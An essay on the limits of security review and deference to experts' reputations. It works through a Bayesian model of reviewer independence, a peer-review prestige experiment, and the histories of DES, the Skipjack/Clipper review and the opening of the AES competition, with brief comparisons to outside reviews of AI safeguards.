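# Open expert review and deference to reputation, from cipher standards to AI safeguards

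## What a review can show, and what trusting the reviewer adds

Security review means looking for weaknesses in a protective system, and outside review is done by people who did not build the system. Outside review matters for ciphers, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and, more recently, for the safeguards that AI companies put around their models, such as filters that block requests for help with building weapons. Almost nobody who depends on these systems can examine them. Someone paying by card relies on the bank, the bank relies on a software supplier, and the supplier relies on a published standard, which in the United States usually comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the end of this chain, a few specialists may have examined the cipher itself, or everyone may have wrongly assumed that someone had.

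From the outside those two situations look much the same. Telling them apart takes some idea of what a review can establish at all.

### A claim that no observation confirms

Calling a system secure means claiming that no workable attack on it exists, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A year without a successful attack could mean that the system is sound, or that it is flawed and nobody has seriously attacked it. Herley mentions that he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This neither shows that the password is strong nor refutes someone who insists that an attacker will guess it one day.

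Engineers in most fields learn from failure fairly quickly. In *The Cult of Schneier*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2009) contrasts the cipher designer with an amateur brain surgeon, who finds out during surgery that reading a book was not enough. A bad cipher still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so its designer learns of the flaw only when someone makes the effort to break it.

Cryptographers can prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, but the proofs start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. For example, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line, is secure as long as a certain computation is too hard to carry out. If that assumption is wrong, the system can be broken even though the proof is valid. Herley adds that attackers may "step outside" the model and use a route that the designers never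 considered.

The main support for a claim of security is a history of failed attacks. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which theories improve by running into counterexamples, and Imre Lakatos's similar account of mathematics. The comparison seems right, but failed attacks count only if the attackers were skilled. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, observed that anyone, expert or beginner, can invent a cipher they can't break themselves, so the inventor's own failure to break it is almost no evidence of security. Stronger evidence comes from years of work by the best cryptanalysts, who look for ways to break a cipher faster than by trying every key. Schneier's own team spent over 1,000 hours attacking its cipher Twofish, mostly by breaking simplified versions and variants, and he attributed the cipher's strength more to that analysis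 than to its design.

He also tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer the same cipher, patched after each break. The cryptographer finally put three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack. He told the amateur to take one and not return until he had found the other two attacks himself, and the amateur never came back.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and who gets to look

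Failed attacks can serve as evidence only if someone is in a position to attack. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, was appalled by the state of French military ciphers, and in 1883 he set out six requirements for an army's cipher system in *La cryptographie militaire*. He relates that during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch from a French attaché reached the war ministry on a Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and his son read the dispatch within a few hours. Kerckhoffs was stunned that professors were recommending, for use in war, ciphers that a moderately practised codebreaker would break in under an hour.

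His second requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into the enemy's hands. The system here means the tables, code books and machines, which too many people handle for them to remain hidden through a campaign. The key is small and stays secret. He wanted the ministry to accept only a method that its military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give keys away.

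The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the idea as "the enemy knows the system". In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern form, that security must lie in the choice of key alone. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a place where a system may break, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. Petitcolas also cautions that designers following the principle must work as though the method were public, but need not publish it. An agency could follow the principle fully and still keep its cipher classified, but outsiders would then have no way of knowing whether it had followed the principle.

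*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) concedes that concealing the design of a well-built system gives an attacker extra work. Concealment becomes a problem when it is the main defence, and it also prevents people who might have reported a flaw from seeing it.

An outsider might come to believe that a system is sound through open review, closed review or deference. In open review, anyone competent may see the full design, attack it and publish the results. In closed review, chosen people see confidential material and may publish only part of what they learn. Deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without checking the grounds. A reader who trusts the outcome of an open review is also deferring, to the reviewers, but the grounds are public, and a stranger who finds a flaw can embarrass everyone who missed it. After a closed review, outsiders don't have the material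 they would need to do this.

Open review has its own weakness, which is that an obscure design can be completely public and still have no reviewers. In 1998, Schneier was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week. He wrote that busy cryptographers examine designs by respected colleagues, designs in large public systems and designs in the academic literature, but don't give a second glance to a cipher that an unknown posts to a newsgroup. This use of reputation is fairly harmless, since it affects where reviewers spend their limited time without settling whether a design is secure.

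### What a clean report is worth

A small calculation helps with the rest. Let q be the probability, before anyone looks, that a design contains a serious flaw. Suppose that each of n reviewers would find the flaw, if it is there, with probability p, independently of the others, and that nobody reports a flaw in a sound design. All n reviewers miss a real flaw with probability (1 − p)^n. The case "flawed, and nobody noticed" therefore has probability q(1 − p)^n, and the case "sound, and nobody found anything" has probability 1 − q. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the flaw is there after every reviewer has come back empty-handed is

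q(1 − p)^n / [q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q]

If q = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the design is as likely to be flawed as not, and each reviewer misses a real flaw seven times out of ten. One clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to only 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. Five clean reports lower it to 14%, and ten to 2.7%. Since none of these reviewers is especially good, the confidence comes from their number and from their having worked separately.

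If ten organisations endorse the design, but nine of them have only read the tenth's report and done no analysis of their own, the list of endorsements is just as long. But only one check took place, so n is 1 and the chance of a flaw is still 41%.

If p = 0, the formula returns q, so the chance stays at 50% whether there are ten reviewers or ten thousand. This happens when the flaw is in a part of the system that reviewers cannot see, or when finding it takes a technique that none of them has.

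Real reviews mostly fall between these cases, because reviewers who read the same literature tend to try the same attacks. Suppose that each reviewer has a 0.6 probability of finding half of all possible flaws, and that no current reviewer would find the other half. The average p is still 0.3, and a single clean report still leaves a 41% chance of a flaw. Ten clean reports leave a 33% chance, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would hardly lower it. Ten reviewers without the shared blind spot would have left a 2.7% chance.

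The prior chance of a flaw also matters. If an amateur's cipher starts at q = 0.9, there is still a 20% chance of a flaw after ten independent reviewers at p = 0.3 find nothing, so it makes some sense to treat an unknown designer's work more severely.

Nobody can read p, the chance that reviewers would find a flaw if one existed, directly from a review. It depends on the reviewers' access, time, skill and incentives. It is lower when they run a fixed set of tests against a system whose real attackers will adapt, which is a particular difficulty with AI safeguards. Readers can at least guess at p if a report describes what the reviewers saw and tried, but not if it contains only a statement that experts found no problems.

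### When it makes sense to take someone's word

Deference can still be reasonable, since people often have no practical alternative. They type card numbers into forms and accept wages from payroll software that they will never be able to inspect. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* argues that this kind of trust has to come from certification, testing and professional norms, because explaining the technology to every user will not create it.

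Taking someone's word is reasonable when they know more than the listener, have a record that somebody can check, and have no interest in misleading. Of these conditions, cryptographers have thought most about the record. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier asks what a stranger who vouches for a system has broken. This is a good question because other people can repeat an attack and see that it works. A list of breaks is also about the closest thing to a measurement of p.

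*Entries Tagged "Schneier's Law"* describes Crown Sterling, a company that said it could break RSA, a widely used encryption method. The company declined to publish its results, saying that would be irresponsible, and instead cited advisers it called "truly experts". The only adviser it named was a privacy researcher, not a cryptographer. Outsiders had no results to check, and the company making the claim had something to sell.

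The condition about interests is the hardest to verify. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, recalling a talk with Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects American communications and breaks those of others. Snow said he would never trust a cipher from a designer who had not first spent a long time cracking codes. When Zimmermann remarked that practically nobody in commercial cryptography met that standard, Snow agreed and said this made the NSA's job much easier. Snow's advice was sound, and he plainly knew more than Zimmermann, but he worked for an organisation that gained when people like Zimmermann made mistakes.

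Someone who plants a flaw exploits this. Suppose the designer of a cipher has built in a back door, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows its secret defeat the system. The designer knows more about the cipher than anyone else, and may have an excellent record, honestly earned on other ciphers. The designer then meets both of the conditions that an outsider can check, which makes the false assurance more persuasive. Counting reviewers does not help much either, because someone planting a flaw, unlike a designer who slips by accident, can choose a place where p is close to zero. Critics suspect this happened with Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised. To guard against a planted flaw, an outsider needs evidence that would hold up even if the designer were lying.

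### Reviewers who defer without meaning to

The reviewers described so far either examined a design or knowingly relied on somebody else. Reviewers may also rely partly on somebody else while believing that they are examining the design themselves. The clearest evidence comes from academic peer review, in which a journal asks specialists whether it should publish a paper.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran an experiment on a finance paper that two of them had written. One was Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. The other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so their affiliation did not distinguish them, and the team kept the paper offline until it had collected all the data. A journal editor on the team invited 3,299 researchers to review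 the paper, of whom 821 accepted and 534 sent in reports.

The team randomly assigned invitees, by institution, to five conditions. In the three that allow the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named Inoua, Smith or nobody as corresponding author. Reviewers knew they were taking part in a study of peer review, but not what the study was about.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
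|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (little known) | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name cut rejections by more than half. It also raised scores on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions, which is about as close as a referee's form comes to requiring a check. Huber and colleagues doubt that reviewers were helping a friend or trying to win favour, since few can have known Smith personally and the authors would never learn who wrote which report. They think it more likely that reviewers who knew Smith's earlier work assumed this paper was equally good.

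In the two remaining conditions, the author's name appeared in the invitation as well as on the manuscript. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation judged the paper less harshly than those who saw it only on the manuscript. Among these self-selected reviewers, the penalty for being unknown, compared with full anonymity, was no longer statistically significant, but the advantage of being famous remained.

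One could defend the reviewers, since a laureate's name is real evidence about a paper and no one knows which rejection rate this paper deserved. But the editor can see the name too, so she needs referees to give her evidence beyond it. If a favourable report rests on the name, she ends up counting the same evidence twice. By the formula, ten such reports may amount to considerably fewer than ten independent checks.

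These figures come from one paper at one finance journal, so they can't be assumed to hold for every kind of prestige. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the standing of the author's country and university, and found only weak effects (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*). Personal fame may be a stronger signal than country or university, or reviewers may have less room to give an author the benefit of the doubt when they read only a short abstract.

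Who picks the reviewers seems to matter too. *PLOS ONE*, a large scientific journal, has let authors suggest reviewers, and *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* compares their recommendations with those of editor-chosen reviewers in the journal's neuroscience section. When both kinds of reviewer judged the same article, the author's nominee was more favourable by about a fifth of a step on a scale of rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance. The gap is modest, and authors may be nominating people who understand the work better as well as people who like it. When the subject of a closed review helped choose the reviewers, outsiders usually see only the verdict, so they cannot tell whether a favourable one reflects better understanding or a liking for the work.

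## Secret designs and chosen reviewers: DES and Skipjack, 1973 to 1998

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988, asked the public to submit a cipher that federal agencies could use for unclassified data. Few people outside the military knew how to design one, so NBS asked the NSA to evaluate the submissions and to supply a cipher itself if there were none. NBS received nothing suitable until it made a second request in August 1974, when IBM, which had been working on encryption for bank cash machines, submitted an entry. That entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for many years the most widely used civilian cipher.

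According to *The Data Encryption Standard*, a 1988 history by NBS staff members Smid and Branstad, NBS published the whole algorithm in March 1975. Anyone could then look for weaknesses in it. But the length of the key and the contents of some internal tables puzzled outsiders, and the NSA had influenced both.

### A public cipher with unexplained parts

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, splitting them into two halves and putting them through sixteen rounds. In each round it mixes one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to scramble the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that the cipher's security depends mostly on these tables. Without them the cipher would be a set of linear equations, which anyone could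 solve for the key.

According to an internal NSA history of the Cold War, originally top secret, some officials opposed helping with the standard because a good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting American telephone traffic on a large scale, which gave it a reason to want better protection at home. Once they had decided to help, officials wondered whether a standard could resist everything except a massive brute-force attack, a search through every possible key. They worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes against shortcuts and pressed the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, before the two sides compromised on 56.

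Outsiders knew nothing of this bargaining, but they did know that the key was 56 bits long. In October 1975 Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, wrote to NBS on behalf of himself and his colleague Whitfield Diffie. He described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. There are 2^56 possible keys, about 7.2 × 10^16, so the machine would test them all in 20 hours. Hellman estimated that it would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. He and Diffie argued that with eight more bits even an intelligence agency could not afford the search, and that with eight fewer almost any organisation of reasonable size could.

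The complaint about the S-boxes was vaguer. NBS had published the tables but not the rules for choosing their entries, and critics worried that whoever chose them had hidden a back door in the tables.

NBS invited the critics to a two-day workshop in September 1976, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) wrote up in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*. The 42 participants could see that the S-boxes were not random. The designer agreed, and said that random S-boxes would have been less secure. He would not disclose the selection rules because some matched rules that the government had classified, but he said that 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut. One participant who had studied the S-boxes found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a back door. The mathematicians looked for an attack better than brute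 force and found none. Most participants accepted the designer's explanation, and the meeting favoured adopting the standard.

To avoid having to trust anyone, some of those present proposed that NBS, the designer and the IEEE (a professional body for engineers) each choose a set of tables. The standard would use a mathematical combination of the three. NBS left the tables unchanged and issued the standard in January 1977.

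Suspicion continued, and the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated. They interviewed people at the NSA, NBS and IBM, wrote a classified study and released a summary a few pages long, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). They concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", had assisted indirectly with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. These conclusions are compatible with the NSA's internal history, but the public summary of this second closed review omitted the most telling fact, that the agency had asked for 48 bits, a length that the 1976 workshop had judged too short for most applications.

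### What the tables were for

The S-boxes turned out to protect against differential cryptanalysis, a method nobody had published in 1976. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference between them through the cipher. DES mixes in the key by flipping some of the message bits. It flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference stays the same, and the attacker can follow it as far as the S-boxes without knowing the key.

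A perfectly even S-box would turn a given input difference into every output difference equally often, and the attacker would learn nothing. Real S-boxes are uneven. Coppersmith gives an example from DES in which one output difference occurs for 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, where an even spread would give 2. The attacker chains likely steps like this one to predict the difference near the end of the cipher, then uses the pairs that fit the prediction to work out bits of the key.

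Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, published the design rules in 1994. One rule was that no output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that the difference passes through cuts the attacker's chances to a quarter or less. Other rules made the difference spread, so that it passes through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes a round, or about 19 over twelve rounds. By this rough estimate, the predicted pattern holds for at most one pair in 4^19, or about 270 billion.

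Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, worked out the method independently in the late 1980s. Their first paper on it, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke versions of DES with up to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 of the 16 rounds faster than brute force. They later extended the attack to the full cipher, but the target machine would have to encrypt about 2^47 messages of the attacker's choosing, or more than a million gigabytes. Coppersmith regarded this as infeasible, and revealed that IBM had known of the method by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design rules would have given away a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

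Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Coppersmith presents the rules as IBM's work, and the designer told the workshop that NBS had published exactly what IBM submitted. The NSA's history describes the agency working closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. These accounts could all be true, since the NSA had given the head of IBM's team, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and brought him in to work on the cipher.

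The workshop's failure to find an attack was weak evidence that the S-boxes were secure, because the participants who were free to speak did not know differential cryptanalysis and would have missed even a severe vulnerability to it. For this kind of flaw, p in the earlier calculation was close to zero. The three-way combination of tables would have ruled out a back door planted by any one party, but it would probably have weakened the cipher, because the combined tables would have satisfied IBM's rules only by luck.

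### Fifty-six bits

DES keys, however, could be found by brute force. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second. Six months later, EFF (1999) reported that the machine, with help from a worldwide team, had found another key in just under 23 hours.

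At the speed of the 1998 machine, the key lengths in this story compare as follows.

| Key length | Where it comes from | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | What the NSA asked for | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | What IBM started with | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | Skipjack, the NSA's cipher of 1993 | about 435,000 years |

Hellman and Diffie were thus about right on the effect of adding or removing eight key bits. But the experts who had defended the 56-bit key had been reasonable. Smid and Branstad report that vendors and prospective users in 1976 thought 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years, and no one publicly broke a DES key in that time. The problem was that the government kept renewing the standard, most recently in December 1993, and by the end of 1997 DES was in more than 700 products.

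The NSA's and IBM's assurances about DES in 1977 proved right about the S-boxes and, in the long run, wrong about the key length, so anyone who trusted or distrusted them on both counts would have been wrong about one. Both assurances came from the same people and concerned the same cipher, so outsiders could not tell from the assurances alone which to trust. They could check the key length with arithmetic and a guess about chip prices, as Hellman had done before the standard came out. But they lacked the technique needed to check the S-boxes, and the people who had it were not allowed to discuss it.

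### Clipper and its secret cipher

The government published the design of DES but withheld the reasons for it. Its next cipher for civilian use was Skipjack, which the NSA designed and kept classified. Skipjack was used in the Clipper chip, which the White House announced on April 16, 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government a way to listen in.

The scheme worked by key escrow, meaning that the government kept copies of the keys. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) describes the steps. Two telephones agree on a fresh key for the call, called the session key. Each chip encrypts the session key under its own permanent key and sends the result, with the chip's identity number, in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Two government bodies, NIST and an office of the Treasury, each hold one half of every chip's permanent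 key. Police with a wiretap order record the call, read the identity number from the field with a special decoder and obtain the two halves. They combine the halves to decrypt the session key, then use the session key to decrypt the call.

The NSA kept Skipjack secret partly to protect this arrangement. If the design became public, a manufacturer could build telephones that worked with Clipper telephones but sent a useless access field, and customers would get the NSA's encryption without giving the government a way to decrypt their calls. The NSA also didn't want to expose design techniques it used in ciphers for classified data.

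This left buyers to rely on the agency's word alone, so the President directed officials to offer respected experts from outside the government access to the confidential details, on the understanding that they would report publicly. This closed review was much like the recent outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports.

### Five reviewers and five weeks

Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*, a newspaper article from that July, that NIST had invited eleven experts. They had to agree to obtain a security clearance and to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the research company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES and was now at the company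 Amperif.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, by Brickell, Denning and colleagues, dated July 28, 1993, describes the panel's work in unusual detail. The five reviewers first met from June 21 to 23 at a research centre in Maryland that did classified work. Skipjack's designer explained the whole algorithm, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The head of the NSA's evaluation team described his team's attempts to break it. Other staff briefed the reviewers on the access field, how the keys were made and how the chip was protected against tampering, and the reviewers found everyone forthcoming.

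They then divided up the work. Brickell specified a set of tests, which Denning refined and ran at the NSA, using some suggestions from Hellman and programming help from NSA staff. She also studied the cipher's structure and whether differential cryptanalysis would work against it. Kent visited the NSA to compare Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew. Tuchman looked into whether someone could take the chip apart and recover the design. Maher developed a way of assessing risks while continuing his regular job of putting the chip into an AT&T telephone, so his employer had a product that depended on the outcome. The five met again from July 19 to 21 to draft the report, which came out about five weeks after their first meeting.

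The reviewers ran statistical tests on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA and found that Skipjack's output looked random and had no correlation with the key or the message. They saw no symmetry in the design that might produce weak keys, and they tried the two most obvious candidates, a key of all zeros and a key of all ones, without finding a problem. In DES, flipping every bit of the key and the message flips every bit of the output, which can halve the work of a brute-force search. Skipjack did not have this property. The reviewers also concluded that differential cryptanalysis would be no faster than trying every key. With close help from Skipjack's designer, they compared its structure with ciphers that protected classified data, and became more confident in it.

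These are sensible checks, but most of them catch only crude mistakes. A cipher can produce random-looking output and still be broken by someone who knows its structure, and nobody would expect a competent agency's back door to show up in a correlation test. The reviewers wrote that a full evaluation, on the scale of the NSA's own or of the public work on DES, would take many person-years and was not feasible in the time they had, so they "concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process".

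What the panel learned about that process was impressive, but nearly all of it was the NSA's account of its own work, so a reader who relied on the panel was still relying largely on the NSA. The NSA had begun the design in 1987 from components with a long history of study, some of it going back more than forty years. Dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year, including newcomers who would not be set in their ways. The designers had removed even features that only resembled possible weaknesses. The head of the evaluation team told the panel he believed that only brute force could break it.

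According to Gomes, NIST had asked for individual findings, but at their June meeting the five reviewers agreed to combine their evaluations in a joint report. They had mostly worked on different things, and the report describes only Denning as having analysed Skipjack's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. On the question that mattered most to users, the panel therefore gave much less assurance than five independent reviewers would have.

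The reviewers reached three conclusions:

- It would be 36 years before breaking Skipjack by brute force cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993, so there was no significant risk from brute force for the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut.
- The design had to stay classified to protect law enforcement and national security, but the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy.

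The last of these amounts to the claim that Skipjack followed Kerckhoffs's principle. To accept it, the public had to trust the five people who had seen the design.

### Where the 36 years came from

The brute-force estimate is the only conclusion any reader could check. A Skipjack key has 80 bits, 24 more than a DES key, so there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many possible keys. The panel assumed that the cost of computing halves every eighteen months. At that rate, the cost takes 36 years (24 halvings × 1.5 years) to fall by a factor of 2^24, so a search for a Skipjack key would cost as much in 2029 as a search for a DES key did in 1993.

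The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion of "no significant risk" also depends on DES itself having been out of reach in 1993. The panel believed this because no one had demonstrated a capability to break DES. The EFF demonstrated one five years later. By the panel's rule, costs would have halved about 3.3 times in those five years, a factor of ten, so a machine like the EFF's would have cost about $2.5 million in 1993. Many governments could have paid that. Someone prepared to spend a thousand times as much, $2.5 billion, would not have to wait for the last ten halvings and could have a machine that breaks Skipjack in 2014 instead of 2029.

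An 80-bit key was still much stronger than DES's, and the panel was right that brute force posed no near-term danger to ordinary users. But the panel used DES as its benchmark, and DES looked safe because the people able to break it either had not tried or had not disclosed that they had succeeded.

### Objections, and the case for the panel

Critics objected before the report came out. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, told Gomes that the panel would see only part of the system, and that someone could interfere with it in "a million other places", including the hardware. His company sold a competing form of encryption, but his point was fair.

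An unsigned message that David Farber (1993) forwarded to his mailing list in June asked whether any of the reviewers was a cryptanalyst. The writer thought they were designers of ciphers and systems at best, and that it takes a cryptanalyst "to think dirty" and see where a design might fail. Schneier and Snow proposed the same test, which is to ask what a reviewer has broken. The writer seems to have mistaken Maher for someone else, and was unfair to Brickell, who had broken a well-known public-key scheme in the 1980s. Still, the panel had too few people who broke ciphers for a living. The best place to find them was the NSA, which had designed the cipher. Outside academics who might have helped would have needed a clearance and a willingness to keep the government's secrets.

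Landau and colleagues, including Denning and Kent, later called the review "limited in scope" and noted its tight schedule. They added that some experts remained sceptical of any classified cipher that the public could not test.

There is still a reasonable case for the panel. If the government was going to use a secret cipher anyway, the alternative was to have no outsiders look at it. The reviewers signed their names to the result, listed what they had tried and admitted what they had not, so a careful reader could form some idea of p. They also had one piece of evidence that didn't depend entirely on the designer's honesty. Skipjack belonged to a family of ciphers that the NSA considered suitable for protecting classified information, and Kent was already familiar with some of them. The agency would be taking a large risk if it protected such information with a type of design it knew to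 be weak. NIST also argued that a back door in the cipher would be unnecessary, since the police could get the keys with a court order. This argument is weaker because it ignores the NSA's interest in foreign communications, which doesn't depend on American wiretap orders.

The main problem is that the panel worded its conclusion on shortcut attacks too strongly. Its evidence supported saying that it had examined the NSA's process and found it thorough. People remember the phrase "no significant risk," but five weeks of part-time work could support that conclusion only if the panel also relied heavily on the NSA's reputation.

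### A flaw in the access field

The five reviewers had called their report interim because parts of the system were still being designed. A final report was to cover the rest, including the access field and the protection of the escrowed keys. The Commerce Department approved Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994.

That spring Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used publicly available material to find a flaw in the access field. As Landau and colleagues summarise it, one party could construct a false field that the other party's chip would accept as valid, but that would not give the police the key to the conversation. This took considerable computing beforehand. It was practical for email and other computer messages, though probably not for the secure telephones of the time.

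NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while letting law enforcement carry out lawful wiretaps. In later remarks quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015), Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, stressed that nothing in Blaze's paper questioned the security that the chip offered its users. He was right, since the flaw left Skipjack untouched and harmed the government, which could lose its access. But that access was the whole reason for having Clipper instead of an ordinary encryption chip, and the reason for keeping Skipjack secret.

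*Re: Black Eye for NSA, NIST, and Denning*, a message Adam Shostack posted in 1994, gives one second-hand explanation for the mistake. Shostack had heard two NSA employees speak at MIT, and he reported that one of them said several times that the agency had produced the escrow system in a hurry and added it to the existing Skipjack cipher. If so, the years of testing that had reassured the panel covered only the cipher. NSA staff had briefed the panel on the access field in June 1993, and the reviewers had put off judging it.

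The final report seems never to have appeared. Landau and colleagues, who included two of the panel's five members, described the review in June 1994 and mentioned only the study of the algorithm. Bidzos had complained that the panel would examine only one part of the system, and the algorithm is the only part on which it published a finding.

### Skipjack in the open

On June 24, 1998, the government declassified Skipjack and published the design on NIST's website. By then NIST was running an open competition for a successor to DES, and many academic cryptanalysts were interested in a cipher designed by the NSA.

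The first results came a day later, on June 25, when five Israeli researchers circulated *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), a note based on "several hours of analysis". They could break a version of Skipjack with 16 of its 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. The attack needed an impractical number of chosen messages, but they thought it might indicate that Skipjack was not a conservative design with a large margin of safety.

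A week later the team found that a small change made Skipjack easy to break. The cipher combines pieces of data with an operation called XOR, which it performs 320 times during an encryption. When the team removed three of these operations and left all 32 rounds in place, they could break the cipher with 500 chosen messages and fewer than a million steps, which takes a personal computer a few seconds. The attack does not apply to the real Skipjack, but it suggested that the design's strength depended on getting some small details exactly right.

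Biham, Biryukov and Shamir published the strongest result the following year; the full version of their paper is *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). Ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that turn up unusually often, but their attack used one that can never turn up. They compare this to British codebreaking against the German Enigma machine, which never encrypted a letter to itself, so codebreakers could rule out any guess that required it to.

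Skipjack handles each block as four 16-bit words. If two messages differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words will be identical after round 16, whatever the key. If two messages differ only in the first word after round 28, working backwards shows that their fourth words were different after round 16. No pair of messages can therefore meet both conditions. The attacker collects pairs that look as though they might have met both and works out which keys would have made that happen. Those keys must be wrong, so the attacker rules them out. After enough pairs, only about an eighth of the keys remain, and the attacker tries these one by one.

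Against 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, the attack takes about 2^78 steps, making it four times faster than trying all 2^80 keys. But it also needs at least 17 billion chosen messages and more than two million terabytes of memory, so it is impractical. Against all 32 rounds, each pair of messages eliminates too few keys for the work involved, and the attack is slower than trying every key.

The panel's finding that there was no significant risk of a shortcut against Skipjack therefore held up, since researchers who now had the full design did not find one that worked on the complete cipher. Even if the attack on 31 rounds had extended to all 32, a fourfold saving is equivalent to shortening the key by two bits. By the panel's own reckoning, that would have taken three years off the 36 years.

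Attackers turned out to be one round away from the full cipher, much closer than the verdict had suggested. Readers in 1993 had been told that the cipher was fit for classified data, that dozens of NSA evaluators had failed to break it and that there was no significant risk. Cryptographers care how many rounds remain unbroken because attacks tend to improve. Biham and Shamir had extended their attack on DES from 15 rounds to all 16 within a few years. Published attacks can also prove weaker than claimed. In 2001 Louis Granboulan found an error in another group's reported attack on 28 rounds of Skipjack, which he could do because both the cipher and the attacks were public.

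The NSA may have known exactly how close an attacker could get and seen no reason to slow the cipher down with extra rounds. That would fit with DES, whose designers had also prepared for attacks that outsiders had not yet discovered. But an outsider could trust a narrow margin only by assuming that the NSA had foreseen every attack that mattered, including ones such as this that nobody had yet published. The panel had the full design and could have asked the NSA how many rounds its evaluators could break. The panel's report gives no figure for any shortened version of the cipher, so readers could not tell whether the margin was wide or narrow until the government released the design.

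## Public cipher competitions and the dispute over openness, 1997 to 2002

NIST held a public competition to replace DES. In January 1997 it announced plans for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked how it should judge the candidates. After receiving written comments and holding a workshop, it called for submissions that September. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) states that each cipher had to be unclassified, fully disclosed and royalty-free worldwide. It had to encrypt 128 bits at a time and accept keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST gave the most weight to security, ahead of cost (which included speed and memory) and qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

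The AES key lengths settled the twenty-year argument over key length in DES. The EFF's 1998 machine would need about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key. The harder question was whether a cipher could be broken by a shortcut faster than trying every key, and NIST relied on what outside cryptographers could find to answer it.

### Rivals as reviewers

NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15, whose designers came from twelve countries. It presented them at a conference in August 1998 and gave the public until the following April to comment. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the 15.

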